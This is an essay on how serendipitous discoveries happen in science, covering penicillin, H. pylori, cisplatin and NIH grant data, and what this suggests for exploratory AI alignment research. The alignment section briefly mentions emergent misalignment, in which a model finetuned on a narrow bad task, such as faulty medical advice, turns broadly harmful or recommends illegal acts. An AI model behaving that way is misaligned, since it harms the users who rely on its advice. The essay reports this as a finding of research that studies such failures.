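# What studies of serendipity in science suggest about organizing exploratory AI research

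## What counts as a serendipitous discovery

In science, a serendipitous discovery is a valuable finding that the researcher either was not looking for or reached by an unexpected route, and that someone had to recognize. X-rays, saccharin and safety glass were all discovered this way. Historians and sociologists have collected such cases since the 1940s, and psychologists and economists later added counts, laboratory studies and natural experiments, mostly on chemistry, biology and medicine. Much of this work has a practical purpose, because if many discoveries are unplanned, the people who fund and run laboratories need to know how much to plan, whom to hire, and how to handle unexpected results.

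People who study AI systems now face the same questions. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Some of its better-known findings began as surprises, including emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after researchers train a model on a narrow bad task. Whether the older studies apply to this work depends first on what counts as serendipity, and writers have used the word in several ways.

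### From Walpole to Merton

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints at length. Walpole had found a link between the Medici and Capello families in an old book of Venetian coats of arms, which he called "almost" a case of serendipity. He took the name from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept discovering, "by accidents and sagacity", things they were not looking for. His definition requires both an accident and sagacity, meaning quickness in drawing the right inference, and it explicitly excludes anything the finder was already looking for.

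Walpole's example fits his definition poorly. One prince works out that a mule blind in the right eye has passed along the road, because it ate only the grass on the left, where the grass was worse. This takes plenty of sagacity but involves hardly any accident, and Steven Shapin, in *American Scientist* (2004), likens the reasoning to that of Sherlock Holmes. Dictionary editors later dropped sagacity from the definition. Campa (2008), in *Making Science by Serendipity*, follows the entries from 1909, when the Century Dictionary still had "accidental sagacity", to 1952, when another dictionary gave "sheer luck". Campa blames such incomplete definitions for the belief that serendipity is just another name for accidental discovery.

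The American sociologist Robert K. Merton defined the idea more exactly in a 1948 article, which Foster and Ellis (2014) quote in detail in *Serendipity and its study*. He described a "serendipity pattern" in which a researcher observes an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum that leads to a new theory or extends an old one. The discovery of nuclear fission illustrates these three properties. In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons and wanted to know whether this produced radium.

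- *Unanticipated*: a study that tests one hypothesis yields a by-product that bears on theories not in question when the work began. Hahn and Strassmann asked about radium and found barium.
- *Anomalous*: the observation conflicts with prevailing theory or with other established facts. A barium atom has little more than half the mass of a uranium atom, and physicists did not expect a neutron to break a nucleus in two.
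- *Strategic*: the fact has implications for general theory. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch saw that the nucleus had split, and worked out why it could.

Merton added that "strategic" refers more to what the observer brings to the datum than to the datum itself, so his definition, like Walpole's, includes the observer's sagacity.

Merton also thought Walpole's definition was too narrow because it excluded discoveries that researchers were looking for. He wanted to include cases where a researcher reaches a planned goal by an unplanned route. The chemist Royston Roberts was stricter and called such cases "pseudo-serendipity", and a later writer put even penicillin among them. The wider definition is more helpful for deciding how to organize research, because even these discoveries depend on someone being free to follow an unplanned route.

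Under any of these definitions, serendipity can be identified only in retrospect. The philosopher Copeland (2023) points out in *Serendipity and the History of the Philosophy of Science* that an accident is not serendipitous science until other scientists accept it as a discovery. People remember and study the accidents that led to discoveries, but not the contaminated dishes and odd readings that came to nothing, including those that would have been fruitful if anyone had looked twice. This bias, called hindsight selection, affects nearly every collection of examples.

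### Four types and four mechanisms

Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive, where he compiled 118 examples, and found hundreds more in the literature. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) sorts them by whether the researcher was searching with a defined problem in mind and whether the discovery solved that problem or a different one. Yaqub named the resulting types after Walpole, Merton, the engineer Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

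| Type | Search | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Targeted | A different problem | In 1897 Eduard Buchner was trying to extract proteins from bacteria for immunization. He found that yeast extract with no whole cells in it still turned sugar into alcohol, which opened the field of enzymology. |
| Mertonian | Targeted | The given problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. |
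| Bushian | Untargeted | A problem that already existed | In 1879 Constantin Fahlberg, who was studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands. It came from saccharin. |
| Stephanian | Untargeted | A problem that came up later | In 1903 Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that a dried film inside held the fragments together. He later learned of injuries from flying glass in car accidents, and made safety glass. |

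Yaqub admits that the boundaries between the types are blurry. Goodyear's discovery is Mertonian because of the ten years that preceded it, but it would look Bushian to someone who considered only the moment at the stove. Fahlberg's search looks more targeted from the side of the sugar import company that paid for his broad programme than it does from the bench. Yaqub also required only that examples be plausible and did not verify them, and Merton suspected that many were exaggerated or apocryphal. The typology is useful for identifying the kind of surprise involved in a discovery, but not for estimating how common each kind is.

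Yaqub also proposes four mechanisms behind serendipity. He believes each is necessary to some degree but unlikely to be sufficient alone.

Serendipity is *theory-led* when a developed expectation makes the odd result stand out, as in the fission experiments. Judah Folkman, for example, had theorized that tumours need to grow their own blood vessels to become large. When a fungus contaminated a dish of blood-vessel cells and stopped their growth, his team was already looking for something with that effect. Serendipity is *observer-led* when it depends on differences between people in skill, instruments and habits of recording. A nurse noticed that jaundiced infants near a sunny window recovered faster, and Yaqub stresses that she worked in a hospital, where staff watch patients closely and report what they see. Doctors followed up her report, and light treatment became standard.

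*Error-borne* serendipity begins with a spill, a contaminated sample or a lapse in procedure. The physicist Max Delbrück recommended "limited sloppiness" and gave an example. Many scientists had exposed bacteria to ultraviolet light and measured how many survived, always under the same lighting. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco were less careful. Their plates were sometimes near a window and sometimes not, and the survival rates differed, which turned out to be an effect of daylight. The sloppiness has to be limited because an untidy experiment is useful only if the researcher knows what varied and can trace the effect back to it.

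In the *network-emergent* case, other people supply what the observer lacks. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not explain the noise in their radio antenna until they contacted physicists who recognized it as radiation left over from the early universe. Yaqub adds that a close-knit, like-minded network may hinder such discoveries, because its members talk one another out of odd ideas.

He tested whether particular mechanisms go with particular types of serendipity and found no clear association (p = 0.28). The anecdotes are unverified, so this is weak evidence either way. Dropped flasks also make better stories than well-kept ward records, so such a collection probably overstates the role of error.

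### Two readings of the prepared mind

Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favours only the prepared mind appears in almost everything written about serendipity. He was referring to the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, who saw a compass needle move near a wire carrying current. Most scholars accept the remark but disagree about what "prepared" means. Merton and his co-author Elinor Barber called the idea of the prepared mind a "psychological black box".

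*Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two views of what makes a mind prepared for serendipitous discovery. The first is that a prepared mind is open to the unexpected. A scientist who looks only for what fits existing beliefs will dismiss an odd observation before its value becomes clear, whereas a more open scientist will explore material only loosely related to the original goal. The second is that preparation comes from deep experience. The value of an unexpected fact is not obvious until someone connects it with a problem, and a newcomer without much background knowledge may dismiss the fact as trivial.

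Both arguments are plausible. A result is anomalous, in Merton's sense, only to somebody with firm expectations, so experience helps people notice it. But the same expectations make it easy to dismiss the result as a mistake, so openness also helps. Whether to hire outsiders and generalists or keep specialists on one topic for years depends partly on which quality matters more.

Case histories cannot settle the question, because almost any successful discoverer looks both open and experienced in retrospect, and equally open or experienced people who missed the same discovery do not appear in them. Nahm and colleagues therefore used a natural experiment, a change imposed from outside that affects some people and not others. The change they studied was a reshelving of journals in university libraries.

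Merton and Barber also suggested that preparation may be partly a property of the workplace. In a passage that *Modelling serendipity in a computational context* (2014) quotes, they wrote that chance particularly favours prepared minds in "microenvironments" where people interact in unplanned ways. If so, a laboratory might do better with both kinds of people working near each other than with one ideal person of either kind.

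### The dispute over planned science

Serendipity became a subject of political argument in the mid-twentieth century. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the British physicist and Marxist J. D. Bernal argued for directing research to social needs. The chemist Michael Polanyi responded with a long polemic. Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, notes that a journey to the Soviet Union in 1935 had also strongly impressed Polanyi. Accidental discovery was a theoretical problem for some of the planners because orthodox Marxists, as Campa reports from Merton and Barber's book, held that material conditions determine which inventions appear, making them predictable in principle.

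Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared scientists to helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If they divide up the pieces and work separately, few pieces will fit together. If one person directs them, the group can do no more than that person can think of. They do best when they work in sight of one another and each responds to the latest piece anyone has placed. Polanyi argued that science advances by steps nobody can predict, and that its practical benefits are "doubly unpredictable". As evidence, he cited a radio broadcast in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb, in which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could name a technical use for relativity. He concluded that people can stop or damage the advance of science but cannot shape it.

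In the United States, the argument came from Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research office. His July 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (republished by the US National Science Foundation, NSF 2023), became a blueprint for post-war science policy. Bush wrote that progress results from "the free play of free intellects", and that discoveries important to medicine often come from "remote and unexpected sources". But he also credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time. He thought that discoveries usually come from free inquiry and that organized effort then turns them into products.

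Support for looser planning also came from industry. Irving Langmuir, a researcher at General Electric, said his best results came about by accident. His director, Willis Whitney, supervised him largely by asking each day whether he was having fun.

Yaqub objects that this treats serendipity as a property of untargeted research. Two of his four types arise when someone is working on a defined problem. Pasteur's work for the French wine industry helped to found bacteriology, and efforts at Bell Labs to remove hiss from telephone lines led to radio astronomy. If surprises are as common in targeted research (work funded or begun to solve a named problem) as in basic research, then their frequency is not a reason to favor basic research. The case for basic research also depends on how serendipity is distributed across the four types and how important the resulting discoveries are. A few very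 important discoveries from untargeted work could still justify paying for it.

Polanyi's relativity example shows that nobody can foresee the uses of a theory. That is a reason not to judge basic research by its expected uses, but it doesn't seem to bear on whether people with a practical goal meet fewer surprises. Yaqub's own reservations are about the pursuit of efficiency. A funder who pays only for the most direct path to a result may remove the stray variation that leads to error-borne discoveries, and the variety of methods that lets someone reach a planned goal by an unplanned route.

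### Alignment research, exploratory and confirmatory

Empirical alignment research is experimental work on AI models, today mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can write, converse and carry out tasks. Much of it consists of three activities. Researchers finetune models, training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to see how its behaviour changes. They test behaviour by giving a model many questions or simulated situations and scoring what it does. They also examine a model's internals, the numerical activity between input and output, for patterns that correspond to a concept or an intention. Most of this work aims at a specific problem, so its surprises will mostly be Walpolian or Mertonian in Yaqub's scheme.

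Whether research is targeted is separate from whether it is exploratory. Exploratory research is done to find out what happens, without a fixed prediction to test. Confirmatory research tests a prediction that the researcher stated before seeing the data. A team with a targeted mission can do either. It might finetune a model on faulty medical advice and then ask it about topics from cooking to politics to see what has changed. Or it might write down a prediction that the finetuned model will recommend illegal acts more often than an unmodified copy, fix the questions and the scoring, and then run the comparison.

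The two kinds of work support different conclusions because a wide search is more likely to produce a false alarm. Suppose a researcher checks 20 unrelated behaviours, and each check has a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An odd result from a wide search is therefore a good reason to run another experiment before announcing a finding. The researcher cannot use the data that suggested a hypothesis as an independent test of it.

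Exploratory and confirmatory research mix in practice. Merton wrote in 1945 that fruitful empirical research both tests hypotheses and originates new ones, and he called the second part its serendipity component. In his account, the unanticipated datum turns up in a study designed to test something else. A strictly confirmatory experiment can therefore produce a serendipitous observation, provided someone looks beyond the measure fixed in advance. That observation then needs its own confirmatory experiment.

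## Case histories from chemistry and medicine

Case histories are the oldest evidence about serendipity, and Yaqub drew all four of his mechanisms from them. Many of the stories come from what discoverers recalled years later, after they had become famous. Penicillin, the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and the cancer drug cisplatin are among the best-known cases, but records made at the time support much more of the usual story for some than for others.

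### Penicillin: the contaminated plate

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, had already made one accidental discovery in 1921, when he noticed that his own nasal mucus dissolved a bacterium growing in a dish. The cause was lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down the cell walls of some bacteria. *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* (Sand, 2019) reports that Fleming said the bacterium had come from his nose during a cold, but his assistant Victor Allison thought it had drifted in from the air. For years afterwards Fleming's team looked for lysozyme in anything they could get, including egg white, snail slime and the tears of zoo animals, but few other scientists took an interest.

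In *The Penicillin Myth*, Blake compares the usual story of Fleming's discovery with the surviving records. In that story, Fleming left plates of staphylococci on his bench when he went on holiday in the summer of 1928, and returned on 3 September to find that a mould had blown in through the window and dissolved the bacteria around it. Nobody wrote anything down in September. Fleming's first notebook entry on the mould, dated 30 October, describes a planned experiment in which he grew the mould first and then put several kinds of bacteria near it. The window entered the story only in 1945, when Fleming mentioned it to a writer, and Goldsworthy and McFarlane (2002), in *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin*, state that the laboratory's windows were fixed shut. The mould more likely came from the laboratory one floor below, where C. J. La Touche kept a large collection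 of moulds and had no hoods to contain the spores.

Fleming's plate is also hard to explain biologically. Penicillin stops bacteria from rebuilding their cell walls as they grow, so it kills growing cells but leaves a mature colony looking much the same. In 1944 Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over fully grown colonies and saw no change. The mould must start growing before the bacteria to produce a plate like the one Fleming photographed, yet no trained bacteriologist would knowingly sow bacteria on a mouldy plate.

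In 1970 Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department, suggested that the mould and the bacteria reached the plate at about the same time, that Fleming did not incubate it, and that cold weather held the bacteria back while the mould grew. Hare could reliably reproduce what the photograph shows if he kept his plates below 20 °C for four or five days. Weather records show a cold spell that began on 28 July 1928 and coincided with Fleming's holiday, although these are outdoor readings and Hare had to infer the temperature at the bench.

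Ichikawa and Ishibashi (2026), in *Preparation of culture plates demonstrating anti-Staphylococcus aureus activity of Penicillium sp*, made similar plates for teaching. When they put mould and staphylococci on a plate together and kept it at 20 °C for five days, a wide clear zone formed. But their mould had already been growing for about a week, and they often transferred some of its old medium with it, which gave it an advantage over a stray spore. Their result supports Hare on the temperature more than on the rest of his account.

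In 1989 the physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein offered a different reconstruction. He thinks Fleming picked up the mould during his search for lysozyme, saw a weak effect in a routine test and did not bother to record it. In October Fleming tried the mould on bacteria that lysozyme does not affect, and when these failed to grow he realized he had something new. On this account, the famous photograph is a later illustration. Blake prefers this version because it needs fewer coincidences. It also explains the two-month gap, but it can be right only if Fleming and his colleagues misremembered which plate they saw, and there is not enough in the records to tell whether they did.

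Which account is right affects what anyone can learn from the case. Fleming's biographer Gwyn Macfarlane listed seven chance events behind the discovery, including the weather, the missed incubation and the plate's escape from a tray of disinfectant. If Root-Bernstein is right, most of these events are irrelevant, and penicillin would be the product of a broad search for one kind of antibacterial substance that turned up a better kind. The head of a laboratory can organize a search like that, whereas chance events such as the weather are outside their control.

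### From the plate to the drug

Fleming published his findings in 1929 and, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, sent the mould to anyone who asked for it. He and two of his research scholars tried to purify the active substance, which was unstable, but could not. He injected the crude broth into a healthy rabbit and found it harmless, but he never injected it into an infected animal, a test that could have shown that it worked inside the body. The biochemist Ernst Chain later said that Fleming didn't think of this experiment. Doctors at the time expected any chemical that killed bacteria to be too toxic for internal use, so the experiment may also have seemed pointless.

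The sulphonamides, drugs that patients could safely take for bacterial infections, changed that expectation after 1935. At Oxford, Chain and the pathologist Howard Florey had been working on lysozyme. In 1938 Chain searched the literature for other substances that microbes produce against one another and came across Fleming's paper. Chain preferred another substance, gramicidin, but Florey insisted on penicillin.

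| Step | Who took it | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to look for substances that dissolve bacteria | Fleming and Allison, from 1921 | Observer-led | Papers from 1922 onwards |
| A penicillin-producing mould got into the laboratory | Nobody on purpose | Error-borne | Hare's inference about La Touche's collection |
| Tested the mould on several kinds of bacteria | Fleming, by 30 October 1928 | Theory-led, if he was comparing it with lysozyme | Notebook entry |
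| Found the 1929 paper and chose penicillin | Chain and Florey, 1938 | Network-emergent | Later recollections |
| Purified it and tested it in animals and patients | Chain, Norman Heatley and others in Florey's team | None: planned work | Papers of 1940 and 1941 |
| Found a mould that produced more | Mary Hunt, at a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois | Observer-led | Retellings that differ in detail |

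Hunt found her mould on a cantaloupe at a local market. Yaqub repeats a claim that it was 3,000 times as potent as Fleming's. That figure is probably too high for the mould as she found it, because other laboratories later bred better strains from it. Her find was lucky, but the laboratory was already collecting hundreds of samples to find a good strain and might well have found one without her.

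### People who saw the effect earlier

In 1874 William Roberts, a physician in Manchester, reported that bacteria grew only with difficulty in liquid where *Penicillium* was flourishing. *Early descriptions of antibiosis*, by Foster and Raoult, describes how the physicist John Tyndall soon saw the same thing on a larger scale. In October 1875 Tyndall exposed 100 tubes of hay, turnip and beef infusion to the air. Eight days later mould had grown in 70 of them, and wherever it was thick the bacteria had died or become inactive and sunk to the bottom. In other trials the bacteria prevailed, and Tyndall called the effect "very capricious".

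Tyndall wanted to know whether germs in the air cause decay. He wasn't trying to answer a medical question, and the struggle between mould and bacteria was a side issue. He also had no pure cultures, so each tube held an unknown mixture of organisms and he couldn't work out why the results varied. Foster and Raoult think he was seeing the effect of penicillin, but a thick layer of mould might also have cut off the bacteria's air.

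Ernest Duchesne, a French student with a medical question, reported the therapeutic effects of a *Penicillium* mould in his 1897 dissertation. But he had few scientific connections, and no one had continued the work by the time he died some years later.

Cecil Paine, a hospital pathologist in Sheffield who had studied under Fleming, treated eight patients with crude penicillin broth in 1930 and 1931. For *C.G. Paine and the Earliest Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy* (1986), Wainwright and Swan interviewed him and found the notes for two of the patients in old ward journals. The three patients with infected beards did not improve, but four of the five with eye infections did. One of the four was a baby who had been in hospital for three months with a gonorrhoeal infection. He started penicillin on 25 November 1930, and a week later both his eyes were clean.

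Paine then took a post at another hospital, where he studied infections after childbirth, and he never published his penicillin results. In old age he called himself "a poor fool who didn't see the obvious". This seems too harsh. He saw that penicillin worked, but his broth varied in strength and spoiled quickly, he had no chemist to purify it, and his new job was on a different subject.

### Whether serendipity belongs to a community

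Paine's case suggests that noticing something valuable is only part of a discovery. *On Serendipity in Science* (Copeland, 2017) goes further, arguing that serendipity emerges from a scientific community rather than from one person's flash of insight. Chance can enter a discovery at many points and involve many people. Someone other than the observer may produce the outcome that makes an observation valuable. The community's expectations also influence whose observations get attention.

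Vitamin C is one of Copeland's examples. Joseph Svirbely had worked on scurvy in Charles King's laboratory and later happened to join Albert Szent-Györgyi's in Hungary. Szent-Györgyi had isolated a chemical, and Svirbely's arrival led to the test that identified it as the vitamin. Copeland concludes that scientists should publish intermediate results early, since they can't know who will be able to use them.

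The history of penicillin partly supports her. Publication was necessary in this case, but far from enough. Chain could build on Fleming's work because Fleming had published it, whereas Paine's unpublished cures had no demonstrable influence. But Roberts and Tyndall also published, and they corresponded with leading scientists of the day, who did not pursue the observation. Florey had been an editor of the journal that printed Fleming's paper, and Paine remembered telling him about the cures, probably in 1932. Florey took no obvious notice, and later said that Paine's work had not influenced him. The right person had the information for years before he acted on it. By the time he did, the sulphonamides had changed what doctors thought possible, and he had a biochemist who could attempt the purification.

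Part of Copeland's claim is also true by definition, because she counts an accident as serendipity only once other scientists accept it as a discovery. She uses this definition to criticize historians who divide the discovery of lithium treatment into an accident, in which lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, and a planned trial in patients with mania. She argues that the lethargy had no value for psychiatry until the trial succeeded. She is right that people would not have called it serendipitous before then. But the division is useful for organizing research, because noticing an odd result and testing it may need different people and different amounts of money.

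### *Helicobacter pylori*

Early observers of penicillin were mostly ignored, but Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, Australia, faced open disagreement when they argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Copeland draws on the philosopher Paul Thagard for this story and Yaqub draws on a popular history, but their accounts agree on the main steps.

1. Warren, a pathologist, noticed spiral bacteria in stomach biopsies in 1979, when specialists believed that the stomach was sterile. He wasn't looking for them, but he happened to use enough magnification to see them. This was observer-led.
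2. Warren failed to interest gastroenterologists until Marshall, a young doctor on rotation, joined him. Marshall also treated a patient's gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) successfully with an antibiotic. The partnership was network-emergent.
3. Marshall tried for months to grow the bacteria. The laboratory assumed they were a type that grows in two days, so it threw out any plate that looked empty after 48 hours. Over Easter 1982 some plates stayed in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared. This was error-borne.
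4. Marshall and others then set out to show that the bacteria caused disease, which was planned work.

The Easter plates are unusually good evidence that a particular step was necessary, because the earlier plates served as a comparison. The 48-hour rule was sensible if the assumption behind it was correct, but nobody following the rule could discover that the assumption was wrong.

Repetition also helped Warren. He might have dismissed one odd biopsy as contamination, but he kept finding the same bacteria next to damaged cells. Recurrence is part of what makes someone stop treating a result as a mistake. The historian Thomas Kuhn held that anomalies accumulate until they force scientists to change their theories, but Copeland notes that he did not explain this shift in how someone sees a result.

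Gastroenterologists had some reasonable doubts, although popular versions of the story blame their stubbornness for the delay that followed. Earlier biopsies had not shown bacteria, and bacteria found beside damaged tissue might have arrived after the damage. In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria, but this gave him gastritis and not an ulcer. Better evidence came from trials in which ulcers returned less often after antibiotics had cleared the infection. A US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, twelve years after the Easter plates. We can't tell from the case history how much of the delay was due to prejudice rather than the time needed to run trials.

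### Cisplatin

Cisplatin has the clearest early record of the three. Barnett Rosenberg, a physicist turned biologist at Michigan State University, was studying whether electric fields affect the growth of bacteria. He and his colleagues reported an effect in *Nature* in 1965, and the title of their article already attributed it to "electrolysis products from a platinum electrode". His motive is less certain. Rosenberg later recalled that the structures inside a dividing cell had reminded him of iron filings around a magnet.

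1. Rosenberg's idea about fields gave the team a reason to run a current through a bacterial culture. The idea did not explain what they saw, but it did lead to the experiment, so the discovery was partly theory-led.
2. The team used platinum electrodes because platinum hardly ever reacts. In this case a little of it dissolved and combined with ammonium and chloride in the medium. This was error-borne.
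3. Loretta VanCamp, who ran the cultures, and Rosenberg saw that the bacteria had stopped dividing but kept growing, into filaments up to 300 times their normal length. This was observer-led.
4. The team checked whether the field was responsible. Bacteria also formed filaments in medium that had already carried the current, with no field present, so the cause had to be chemical.
5. With help from chemists, the team traced the effect to certain platinum compounds, including cisplatin. This was network-emergent.
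6. Rosenberg reasoned that a substance that stops cells dividing might stop tumours. His team reported in 1969 that cisplatin worked against tumours in mice, and US regulators approved it for patients in 1978.

Without the check in step 4, the team might have reported that electric fields stop cell division, and cisplatin's effect could have gone unnoticed. Chemists had known about the compound since the 1840s, but for over a century nobody had a reason to test it on cells.

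### What case histories can and cannot show

These cases show that each of Yaqub's mechanisms can operate and that several usually operate together. They can also show that a step was necessary in a particular instance, most convincingly when the same people had already tried without it and failed, as Marshall had before Easter. Detailed histories like these can reveal work that shorter accounts leave out, such as Rosenberg's control experiment.

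Case histories can't show how often accidents lead to discoveries. In the case of penicillin, nobody counted the contaminated plates that bacteriologists threw away. Mould gets onto culture plates all the time, and Hare remarked that if contamination were enough, somebody would have discovered penicillin when Fleming was a child.

Case histories cannot show which habits cause discoveries. Fleming kept old plates longer than he needed to, and writers often give this as a reason for his success. But if nine out of ten bacteriologists did the same, whether famous or obscure, the habit would explain little about why some succeeded. Case histories rarely include the obscure ones, so they can't rule this out. Sand makes the related point that a scientist with all of Fleming's skill but without his luck would not have received the Nobel Prize.

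Adding missed discoveries to the collection helps less than it might seem to, because they are also selected in hindsight. Paine's work became known because Florey, after penicillin had succeeded, mentioned it to a journalist who was writing a book about the drug. If the Oxford team had failed, there would have been no such book, and probably nobody would have searched the Sheffield ward journals half a century later. Historians can recognize a missed discovery only if somebody else eventually makes it. Measuring how often research produces valuable surprises therefore requires choosing which projects to study before knowing how they turned out.

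## How often research produces results it did not aim at

Grant records make it possible to count how often research produces results it did not aim at, because they record a project's purpose before it has any results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, keeps good records and has argued for decades about what they would show. In 1946 the first director of its grants programme wrote that the "bypaths" of an investigation often lead to more important findings than the main line of work. Later NIH leaders used the same idea to resist patient groups and members of Congress who wanted more money for particular diseases and expected it to lead to advances against those diseases.

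### Grants and the papers that came out of them

*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) compared the subjects of NIH grants with those of the resulting papers. Since 2008 the NIH has labelled its grants with categories from a standard list, which now has 293 entries. The categories include diseases, such as asthma, and fields or methods, such as genetics and biomedical imaging. The average grant in the study had about six categories.

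The NIH assigns categories to grants but not to papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a text classifier to categorize the papers. They trained it on grant abstracts and the NIH's categories for those grants, so that it could match words to categories. They then ran it on the papers' abstracts, and called a category "unexpected" if the paper had it and the grant did not. Suppose a grant has the categories "breast cancer" and "cancer", and the classifier labels a resulting paper "breast cancer", "cancer" and "genetics". One of the paper's three categories, "genetics", is unexpected.

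The study covers 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016, and about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one unexpected category. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so Aslan and colleagues also merged similar ones into 32 clusters, which lowered the figure to 58%. On average, 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected, or 33% after merging. Only 13% of papers had no category in common with their grant, or 11% after merging. NIH research usually extends beyond its stated subject but is seldom entirely outside it, so both sides in the dispute over planned science can find support in these results.

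### Errors in the count

Aslan and colleagues held back a tenth of the grant abstracts to test the classifier. They scored each abstract by dividing the number of categories that the classifier and the NIH both assigned by the number that either assigned. The median score was 80%, so the classifier was good but made regular mistakes, and a mistake can look like an unexpected research result.

To allow for the classifier's errors, they worked out how often it was wrong about each category, deleted unexpected categories at random at that rate, and repeated this 100 times. The share of papers with an unexpected category fell only from 70% to 66%, or from 58% to 55% after merging.

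This correction may be too small. A wrong category is less likely to match the grant than a right one, so errors will tend to fall among the unexpected categories. Suppose each paper has five categories, two of them unexpected, and a tenth of all categories are wrong, an average of half a category per paper. If all the errors are among the unexpected categories, a quarter of those are wrong, but the simulation would delete only a tenth. But the simulation also ignores unexpected categories that the classifier missed, and including them would raise the count.

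Aslan and colleagues also checked the method by hand. They took 40 disease-focused grants at random, with one paper from each, and shuffled the abstracts. Two expert reviewers then assigned diseases to each abstract using a different system, the International Classification of Diseases. Two pairs were excluded because one abstract in each fitted no disease code, which left 38.

| | Reviewers found an unexpected disease | Reviewers found none |
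|---|---|---|
| Classifier found an unexpected disease | 18 | 1 |
| Classifier found none | 4 | 15 |

The two methods agreed on 33 of the 38 pairs, and the reviewers found slightly more unexpected diseases than the classifier. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, so 18 out of 19 is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The check also covers only diseases, while the main figures include fields and methods, which nobody checked by hand.

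Another problem is that many papers credit several grants, so the 1.25 million pairs contain only about 716,000 different papers. If a team with one grant for asthma and another for imaging publishes a paper on imaging the lungs of people with asthma, the paper can have an unexpected category relative to each grant without surprising anyone.

### Whether a new category means a discovery

A new category shows that the paper's subject differs from the grant's, but not that anyone was surprised. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest interviewing researchers to find out. A cancer team that begins to use genetic methods adds a category, but it may have planned to use them all along. Yaqub had warned earlier that grant proposals are poor evidence of what scientists expect, because applicants write what they think will win the money. Such proposals would make research look more serendipitous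 than it is.

The measure also misses many serendipitous discoveries. In Mertonian serendipity, the researcher solves the original problem by an unexpected route, so the subject stays the same. If Fleming had held a grant to look for antibacterial substances, his paper on penicillin would have matched the grant's subject, and the measure would not have counted it as unexpected.

New categories don't seem to be a sign of an important paper either. When Aslan and colleagues considered only the most cited 10%, 5% or 1% of papers, their main results changed by at most 1.4%. If unexpected categories usually came from discoveries, they should be more common among papers that other scientists found useful. The 70% figure is best read as a measure of how much research subjects shift. Serendipity could be much less common, and we can't work out its frequency from this study.

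### Targeted and open calls

The same data can still help answer the narrower question of whether targeting keeps research closer to its stated subject. Some NIH grants come from requests for applications, in which an institute sets money aside for a narrowly defined area. These targeted calls produced 2% of NIH grants in 1985 and over 25% by 2015. Aslan and colleagues compared the resulting grants with other grants, adjusting for grant size, number of categories, starting year, funding institute and time until publication. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

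| Type of grant | Papers with any unexpected category | The same, after merging | Share of categories that were unexpected | The same, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a targeted call | +4.4 | +4.7 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| About a disease | 0.0 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −3.9 |
| Clinical research | +2.6 | +2.1 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| R01 or equivalent | −6.2 | −6.6 | −5.4 | −4.8 |

Papers funded by the R01, the NIH's main grant for projects that investigators propose themselves, stayed closer to the stated subject than papers from other grants. Papers from targeted calls strayed slightly further. Both findings are the opposite of what we would expect if targeting suppressed surprises. Research about a disease stayed slightly closer to its subject on most measures, as defenders of basic research would expect. Results for clinical research were mixed.

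The result for targeted calls is an association and may have ordinary explanations. Scientists may present work they already wanted to do as an answer to the call, then carry on with it. Targeted calls also fund many large cooperative projects, whose papers are likely to credit several grants. When Aslan and colleagues adjusted for the broad type of grant, the difference fell from 4.4 points to 2.8. Among R01 and equivalent grants alone, it was 3.5 points. The mix of grant types therefore doesn't explain all of the difference, and the result gives no sign that targeted calls reduce the spread of research into other subjects.

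Similarly, Li et al. (2017) linked 27 years of life-science patents to NIH grants and found that basic and applied grants led to patents about equally often. Neither study randomly assigned scientists to targeted or open calls, so the people who answer a call may differ from those who don't.

### Counting drugs

Bhaven Sampat, one of Yaqub's co-authors on the 2024 study, wrote with him in a 2015 conference abstract that serendipity is "a hypothesis, not a fact". Before the 2024 study, Sampat had also traced NIH grants through to marketed drugs. Most NIH institutes are responsible for particular diseases. Mark McKenna, who reviewed a 2014 version of this work for the online law journal Jotwell, writes that Sampat compared each institute's diseases with the subjects of the papers it funded, then with the patents that cited those papers, and then with the drugs those patents covered.

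Between 50% and 60% of the papers were outside the institute's main disease area, and nearly half of the drugs were linked to a grant in a different area. The share was lower for drugs that NIH-funded researchers had patented themselves. About 30% of these came from basic grants with no disease focus. Of those that came from disease-focused grants, 23% were first approved for a different disease.

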